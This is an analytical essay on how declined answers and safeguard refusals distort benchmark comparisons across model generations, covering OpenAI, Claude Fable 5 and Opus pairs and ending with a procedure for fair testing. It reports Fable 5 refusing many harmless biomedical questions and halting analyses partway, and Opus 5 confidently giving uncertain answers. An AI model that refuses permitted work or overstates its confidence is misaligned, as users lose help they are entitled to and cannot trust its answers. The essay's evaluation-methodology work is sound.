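Multiple-choice tests can also show losses when researchers track each question separately. *Mapping Post-Training Forgetting in Language Models at Scale* (Harmon, Hochlehnert et al., 2025) compared nearly 30 combinations of models and training methods on 12 benchmarks, counting the questions a model answered correctly before post-training and incorrectly afterwards. An average score can hide these losses because newly correct answers offset them.

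Some of these changes are only lucky guesses that later turn into unlucky ones. If a model's accuracy is *a* before training and *b* afterwards, and each question has *k* options, the expected share of such changes is

(1 − *a*)/(*k* − 1) × (1 − *b*)

Harmon and colleagues subtract this from the observed share. Suppose accuracy falls from 80% to 70% on questions with four options, and 10% of answers change from right to wrong. The formula attributes 2 points to luck, which leaves 8. (The paper gives about 6 for this example, which doesn't follow from its formula.)

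After this correction, tuning base versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1 into chat models caused low to moderate forgetting, with the most on questions about culture and general knowledge. Larger models forgot less. The tuned models also correctly answered many questions that the base models had got wrong, especially in maths. Apologies probably did not cause the losses, since the prompts required an answer in a fixed multiple-choice format. The base models were given examples of that format, which makes the comparison fairer. But Harmon and colleagues caution that a question counted as forgotten may reflect a failure to draw out knowledge the model still has.

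Wu, Khan and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable Latent Knowledge Estimation in LLMs*, tested models' knowledge without asking questions. They gave each model a list of pairs, such as "Feynman 1918 Heisenberg 1901 Einstein", and the model had to work out from the pattern that a birth year came next. On four open models, this drew out 61% of the facts tested, compared with 45% for prompts written by people. In another version of the test, they compared the probabilities that a model gave to 100 possible answers, so the model could not decline to answer.

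Wu, Khan and colleagues used the list method to compare 49 open models on 20,000 facts from Wikidata, and report that tuning reduced the amount of knowledge they could extract. A model is unlikely to respond to a list of names and years with an apology, so non-answers are a poor explanation for this result. The format may still favour base models, which are trained only to continue text.

The evidence suggests that tuning changes more than style, since it can lower the probability of a right answer even when the model doesn't decline. But "forgotten" is too strong a word for the missing facts, because they often come back with a different prompt or a list of options. A fact that appears in 2% of samples is effectively lost to someone who asks once, but a tester measuring stored knowledge would still count it as present.

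Non-answers seem to be a minor cause of the gaps in FACT-BENCH and the instruction-tax study, because both used prompts or output formats that discourage them. This doesn't carry over to tests that ask a chat model plain questions and let it decline. Claude Sonnet 4 declined 85% of SimpleQA questions when the prompt allowed it, and by the earlier estimate it would have got about 18 more right per 100 questions if it had been required to answer. That is more than the gap between the two versions of Mistral-7B. Researchers comparing base and chat models under those conditions could easily blame forgetting for a gap that came mostly from the chat model declining to answer.

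## What non-answers do to comparisons of model generations

When a developer releases a new model, people compare its score with its predecessor's and read the difference as a gain or loss of knowledge. But a new version may also be more or less willing to answer. The share of questions a model gets right is its forced accuracy (the share it would get right if it had to answer everything) minus its false refusals, so

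change in overall correct = change in forced accuracy − change in false refusals

Suppose forced accuracy rises from 40% to 44% between versions, while false refusals rise from 1% of all questions to 9%. The overall share of correct answers is forced accuracy minus false refusals, so it falls from 39% to 35%, and the newer version scores lower even though it can answer more questions correctly. An ordinary test measures only the overall share, not the two rates that determine it.

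### o4-mini and its successor

OpenAI's summary *Why Language Models Hallucinate* compares two of the company's small reasoning models on SimpleQA. The older one, o4-mini, got 24% of the questions right, and the newer gpt-5-thinking-mini got 22%. A chart of accuracy would show almost no change, but o4-mini got 75% wrong and declined to answer 1%, while gpt-5-thinking-mini got 26% wrong and declined to answer 52%.

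SimpleQA Verified, by Haas and colleagues, and the closed-book part of the FACTS Leaderboard, by Cheng and colleagues, also appear to include the same pair. Both list the newer model as GPT-5 mini.

| Test | Model | Correct | Declined | Wrong | Correct given attempted | Possible forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | o4-mini | 24% | 1% | 75% | 24% | 24–25% |
| SimpleQA | GPT-5 mini | 22% | 52% | 26% | 46% | 22–74% |
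| SimpleQA Verified | o4-mini | 23.0% | 3.5% | 73.5% | 23.8% | 23.0–26.5% |
| SimpleQA Verified | GPT-5 mini | 17.3% | 59.6% | 23.1% | 42.8% | 17.3–76.9% |
| FACTS | o4-mini | 20.4% | 10.5% | 69.1% | 22.9% | 20.4–30.9% |
| FACTS | GPT-5 mini | 16.0% | 67.6% | 16.4% | 49.6% | 16.0–83.6% |

(For FACTS, the "wrong" column also includes the few replies that the grader labelled "unknown".)

The older model has the higher accuracy in all three tests. In the main FACTS table, the gap looks statistically significant because the 95% intervals around the two scores don't overlap. But those intervals account only for chance in which questions were selected, not for the much larger uncertainty about the two-thirds of the questions that GPT-5 mini declined.

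GPT-5 mini would have matched o4-mini's overall correct rate by getting only about 4% of its declined questions right on SimpleQA, 10% on SimpleQA Verified and 7% on FACTS. To match the best accuracy o4-mini could have had if forced to answer every question, it would have needed 6%, 15% and 22% respectively. When Moon forced OLMo 3 to answer the questions it had declined, it got 32% right. That was a different model on different questions, so it proves nothing about GPT-5 mini, but GPT-5 mini probably knew at least as much as o4-mini, and possibly more.

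The SimpleQA figures also rule out the possibility that GPT-5 mini knew only as much as o4-mini and declined more questions at random. If o4-mini had declined another 51 questions in every 100 at random, it would have lost about 12 of its 24 right answers, but GPT-5 mini got only 2 fewer right than o4-mini. Either GPT-5 mini was good at choosing which questions to decline, or it knew more of the answers to begin with. The shares of right, wrong and declined answers are consistent with both explanations, but a forced-answer pass would distinguish them.

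### GPT-5, o3 and other pairs on FACTS

The larger OpenAI models show the same pattern to a lesser degree. On the FACTS closed-book questions, o3 answered 57.0% of all questions correctly and the newer GPT-5 answered 55.7%, but GPT-5 was more accurate when each model was scored only on the questions it attempted, by 64.3% to 58.2%. Cheng and colleagues use these two models to illustrate the trade-off between the two scores.

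| Model | Overall correct | Declined | Correct given attempted | F-score | Possible forced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 57.0% | 1.9% | 58.2% | 57.6 | 57.0–58.9% |
| GPT-5 | 55.7% | 13.3% | 64.3% | 59.7 | 55.7–69.0% |
| GPT-5.1 | 43.2% | 11.3% | 48.7% | 45.8 | 43.2–54.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 20.3% | 45.1% | 37.2% | 26.3 | 20.3–65.4% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 28.9% | 31.3% | 42.2% | 34.3 | 28.9–60.2% |
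| Claude 4.1 Opus | 33.2% | 29.9% | 47.4% | 39.0 | 33.2–63.1% |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 30.5% | 14.0% | 35.5% | 32.8 | 30.5–44.5% |

Per 100 questions, GPT-5 declined about 11 more than o3, gave 10 fewer wrong answers and gave 1 fewer right answer. The difference in right answers is weak evidence of any change because it is smaller than the margin of error of about 2 points on each score. GPT-5's lead on attempted questions does not prove that it had stored more knowledge, because that figure covers only the 87% of questions it did not decline. GPT-5 would have matched o3's 57.0% if it had answered a tenth of its declined questions correctly, and o3's best case if it had answered a quarter of them correctly.

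Non-answers can't explain every drop between versions. GPT-5.1 declined slightly fewer questions than GPT-5 but answered 12.5 percentage points fewer correctly. Even if it had answered every declined question correctly, it would have reached only 54.5%, below GPT-5. So GPT-5.1 produced fewer of the facts in this test. It may have stored fewer or reasoned less before answering, and *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* found that reasoning matters a great deal for recall.

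In the Claude pairs, the newer model answered more often. From Claude 4 Sonnet to 4.5 Sonnet, the share of questions declined fell by 13.8 points and the share answered correctly rose by 8.6. Answering more often could explain the whole gain only if the newer model was right on 62% of the extra questions it attempted. It was right on 42% of all its attempts, and the extra questions were probably harder than average, so much of the gain must have another source. Reasoning may be part of it, since the main FACTS table lists the newer model as the "Thinking" version.

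Claude 4.5 Opus declined fewer than half as many questions as Claude 4.1 Opus and still got fewer right. If Claude 4.1 Opus had been forced to answer every question and had got just 10% of its declined ones right, its accuracy would have been about 36%. To match that, Claude 4.5 Opus would have needed to get 41% of its declined questions right, a higher rate than it achieved on the questions it answered. Claude 4.1 Opus therefore probably had more factual knowledge, and the difference looked smaller than it was because Claude 4.5 Opus declined fewer questions.

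### Claude Fable 5 on medical exam questions

In the OpenAI and FACTS comparisons, the models mostly declined because they were unsure. Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic released to the public in June 2026, also declines questions because of safeguards against misuse in fields such as biology. *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems* (Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues, 2026) compared it with two earlier Claude models and GPT-5 on eight biomedical benchmarks, scoring every reply against a fixed answer key and recording refusals separately.

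Four of the benchmarks use only text, and the table covers three of them. MedQA has questions in the style of the US medical licensing exam, and MedXpertQA has harder ones from specialist board exams. PubMedQA gives the model a research paper's abstract and asks a question about it to be answered yes, no or maybe, so it tests reading more than stored knowledge.

| Test | Refused by Fable 5 | Fable 5, all questions | Fable 5, answered questions | Opus 4.8 | Opus 4.6 | GPT-5 |
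|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 222 of 1,273 (17.4%) | 79.7% | 96.6% | 95.0% | 94.3% | 96.0% |
| PubMedQA | 200 of 1,000 (20.0%) | 65.0% | 81.3% | 75.2% | 76.6% | 71.7% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | 305 of 2,450 (12.4%) | 57.7% | 66.1% | 52.7% | 50.5% | 54.6% |

The other three models refused at most 0.4% of the questions on any of these tests. With refusals counted as wrong, Fable 5 came last on MedQA and PubMedQA, about 15 and 10 points behind Opus 4.8. A reader who saw only those scores would conclude that Anthropic's newest model had less medical knowledge than its predecessors.

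Most of these refusals provide no information about what the model knows. On MedXpertQA, 87% of them contained a refusal code and no text, which suggests that a filter stopped the reply before the model wrote anything. In the other 13%, the model had already produced substantial clinical reasoning when the reply was blocked.

Okonkwo and colleagues could not identify the cause from outside. They expected blocked questions to go to Opus 4.8, as Anthropic's release notes described, but found no sign of this in any of the 1,945 refusals they logged. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in a newsletter from the education company DeepLearning.AI, offers a likely explanation. Anthropic's apps automatically sent flagged questions to Opus 4.8, but developers using the programming interface got a plain refusal unless they turned this fallback on.

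The most extreme result came from RareBench, which asks for a ranked list of diagnoses from a patient's symptoms. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases, and only six replies could be scored. The published share of correct first guesses, 0.36%, must be 4 out of 1,122. Okonkwo and colleagues say they computed it on the six scored replies, but 4 out of 6 would be 67%. Neither percentage measures how well Fable 5 diagnoses rare diseases.

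### Why dropping the refused questions isn't a clean repair

Okonkwo and colleagues leave out the refused questions and conclude that Fable 5 matches or beats every other model in the study. But this compares Fable 5's score on part of each test with the other models' scores on nearly all of it. If the refused questions were harder than the rest, Fable 5 was scored on easier questions than the other models were.

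On PubMedQA, for example, Opus 4.6 answered 766 of the 1,000 questions correctly, while Fable 5 refused 200. If Opus 4.6 got half of those 200 right, it answered 666 of the other 800 correctly, or 83.3%, which is higher than Fable 5's 81.3%. If it got 80% of the 200 right, its score on the other 800 was 75.8%, well below Fable 5's. Which model ranks higher therefore depends on how many of the refused questions Opus 4.6 got right. The published totals don't include that number, but the researchers logged every reply and could calculate it.

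On MedQA, Fable 5 missed 258 questions, 215 of which the other three models all answered correctly. Okonkwo and colleagues take this as a sign that refusals rather than hard questions held Fable 5's score down. The result supports that conclusion, but it doesn't establish that Fable 5 was the better model on the questions it answered.

Only 36 of Fable 5's 258 misses were wrong answers, so at least 179 of the 222 questions it refused were answered correctly by all three other models. Opus 4.8 got about 1,209 questions right in total, including between 179 and 222 of the refused ones, so its accuracy on the 1,051 questions that Fable 5 answered was between 93.9% and 98.0%. The same calculation for GPT-5 gives 95.1% to 99.2%. Fable 5's 96.6% lies inside both ranges, so either model may have been more accurate than Fable 5 on those questions.

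The refusals also changed the mix of topics among the answered questions. Questions from Step 1 of the exam, which covers basic science such as physiology and pharmacology, made up 92.3% of the refused questions but 45.1% of the answered ones. Fable 5 must therefore have refused about 30% of the Step 1 questions and about 3% of the others. A tester can correct for the mix by scoring Step 1 separately and weighting it by its share of the full test, but this assumes that the refused Step 1 questions were as hard as the answered ones.

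Bounds don't require that assumption. Fable 5's forced accuracy would be between 79.7% and 97.2% on MedQA, and between 65% and 85% on PubMedQA. To equal Opus 4.8 on MedQA, it would have needed to get 87% of the refused questions right, which is quite likely for a model that got 96.6% of the others right. To equal Opus 4.6 on PubMedQA, it would have needed to get 58% of the refused questions right.

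The MedXpertQA result is firmer because Fable 5's lead doesn't depend on any guess about what it would have answered. Even with all 305 refusals counted as wrong, it scored 57.7%, higher than the other models.

### Comparing models on the questions both answered

A better fix is to score both models only on the questions that both attempted. Models A and B from the first section had stored the same 40 answers but scored 40% and 60% on correct given attempted. Each got 30 right on the 50 questions that both attempted, so the matched comparison correctly gives a tie.

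The matched comparison works there because the two models have stored the same facts. Suppose instead that each model has stored 40 answers, only 20 of which are the same, and that the newer model declines every question whose answer it hasn't stored. The shared set is then the 40 questions the newer model can answer. The newer model scores 100% on them and the older model 50%, even though both have stored the same number of answers. When a model declines questions because it is unsure, the ones left are those it is most likely to get right, so a matched comparison favours it.

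Policy refusals are less of a problem here, because the safeguards select by topic rather than by what the model knows. Matching therefore suits Fable 5 better than GPT-5 mini, although the result covers only the topics that the safeguards allow. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes one such comparison on Agents' Last Exam, a test of long practical tasks. On the tasks that Fable 5 completed without help from Opus 4.8, it passed 22.8%, compared with 23.8% for GPT-5.5 and 15.8% for Opus 4.8. Across all tasks, with Opus 4.8 filling in, Fable 5 scored 22.0% and GPT-5.5 scored 24.0%.

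### What model cards and leaderboards report

Some developers now publish the shares of correct, incorrect and declined answers for successive model versions. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 charts these shares for the public AA-Omniscience questions. An earlier card did the same for an internal set of hard questions. According to *Honesty & Hallucinations*, an online summary of that card, Claude Mythos Preview got 60.1% of the hard questions right and was unsure on 12.9%, which leaves 27.0% wrong.

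In the September card, Mythos 5.1 declined fewer questions than Mythos 5 and gave both more right and more wrong answers. Its net score, correct minus incorrect, was 0.57 on a scale from −1 to 1, slightly below its predecessor's but within the error bars. If the two models did equally well on the questions that both attempted, Mythos 5.1 must have been right on about half of the extra ones. Accuracy alone would suggest an improvement that the net score doesn't show, and answering more questions could explain both results without any new knowledge.

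Anthropic ran this test on Mythos 5.1, which has the same weights as Fable 5.1 but looser safeguards in some fields, so the "declined" share should include fewer policy refusals. Most outside testers can't do the same, because only approved users have access to Mythos.

A newer model can also score higher on a benchmark that penalizes errors even though it guesses more often. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* reports that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8 on AA-Omniscience but also answered more often when it was uncertain. Anthropic also found many cases in which Opus 5 confidently gave an answer it was unsure of.

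Many headline charts still show only one number. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* criticized leaderboards and model cards in 2025 for relying mainly on accuracy. The FACTS Leaderboard, for example, lists only accuracy in its main table and puts the share of declined questions in a separate table for the closed-book test. Artificial Analysis (2025) does better by publishing accuracy, the hallucination rate and a penalized score side by side.

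Fable 5's published scores are also harder to compare, because they may include another model's answers. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Fable 5 with the fallback enabled and found that it switched to Opus 4.8 in about 8% of the tasks in the overall index. These switches were mostly on science questions, including some from AA-Omniscience, so Fable 5's score of 40 on that benchmark partly reflects Opus 4.8's answers.

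Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5* (2026) also reports scores with the fallback, including 93.18% on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. *Claude's Benchmark Problems* counts refusals as failures and gives a score of 55.56%, which drops the model from second place to 94th. The score of 93.18% published under Fable 5's name therefore included right answers from Opus 4.8 to about 38% of the questions.

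LatchBio's *When it answers, Fable 5.1 is strong* reports that the next version still refused many biological queries, including harmless ones, and often stopped partway through an analysis. The figures in Vals AI's *Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) show how much the scoring choice matters. On SRE Bench, which isn't a test of recall, other models helped with 195 of the 262 tasks. The score was 22.90% with their help and 10.69% with those tasks counted as failures. Dropping the 195 tasks would give 28 out of 67, or 42%.

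### A procedure for a fair comparison

A tester who wants to know how two generations differ can avoid most of these problems as follows:

1. Run both models afresh on the same questions, with the same prompt, settings and grader. An old published score may come from a different grader or a prompt that invited more non-answers, and the difference would then look like progress. Amount of reasoning belongs among the fixed settings because it affects recall. Two versions can also react differently to the same wording, so it is worth repeating the test with a second prompt.

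2. Avoid questions that were selected because one of the models, or a close relative, got them wrong. Haas and colleagues favoured questions that GPT-4o and two other models had failed, and GPT-4o then scored 3.5 points lower on their test than on the original SimpleQA, while o4-mini scored 2.9 points higher. A filter like this makes the older model look worse next to its successor. Cheng and colleagues avoided it by filtering with open models that were not in the comparison.

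3. Publish the shares of correct, wrong and declined questions for each model, along with any replies the grader couldn't label. Readers can then calculate whichever score they prefer and work out the range of possible forced accuracy. With accuracy alone, nobody could have seen that o4-mini gave almost three times as many wrong answers as its successor.

4. Count policy refusals separately from statements of ignorance, and log which model wrote each answer. A refusal code from the programming interface is better evidence than the wording of an apology. A developer can loosen a safeguard without changing the model's weights, so a score that mixes the two kinds of non-answer may change even though the model has learned nothing.

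5. Put the declined questions to each model again and require an answer. This replaces the guess about false refusals with a measurement, and the older model needs it as much as the newer one. It won't work for most policy refusals. When Okonkwo and colleagues repeated the refused RareBench cases with a more neutral prompt, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of 1,115. Unless the tester has access to a version with fewer safeguards, these questions should stay in the results as a range.

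6. Calculate an uncertainty interval for the difference between the models, using the fact that both answered the same questions. If only the newer model was right on *n* questions, only the older one on *m*, and the test has *T* questions, the difference in accuracy is (*n* − *m*)/*T* and its standard error is

 √(*n* + *m* − (*n* − *m*)²/*T*)/*T*

With 1,000 questions, *n* = 120 and *m* = 90, the newer model leads by 3.0 points, plus or minus 2.8 points at the 95% level. Treating the runs as independent would give a margin of about 4.4 points for models that get roughly half the questions right, and the lead would look like noise. Any range left by policy refusals adds to the margin of error, because asking more questions doesn't narrow that range.

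7. Choose the score before seeing the results, according to what the comparison is for. Forced accuracy is the best of these scores for stored knowledge. For what a user gets by default, the right score is overall correct for the product as sold, with refusals counted as failures and any fallback model left on. For reliability, a penalized score is suitable if the tester states the penalty and can defend it for the intended use. A tester who chooses afterwards can make either o3 or GPT-5 the winner on the same set of replies.
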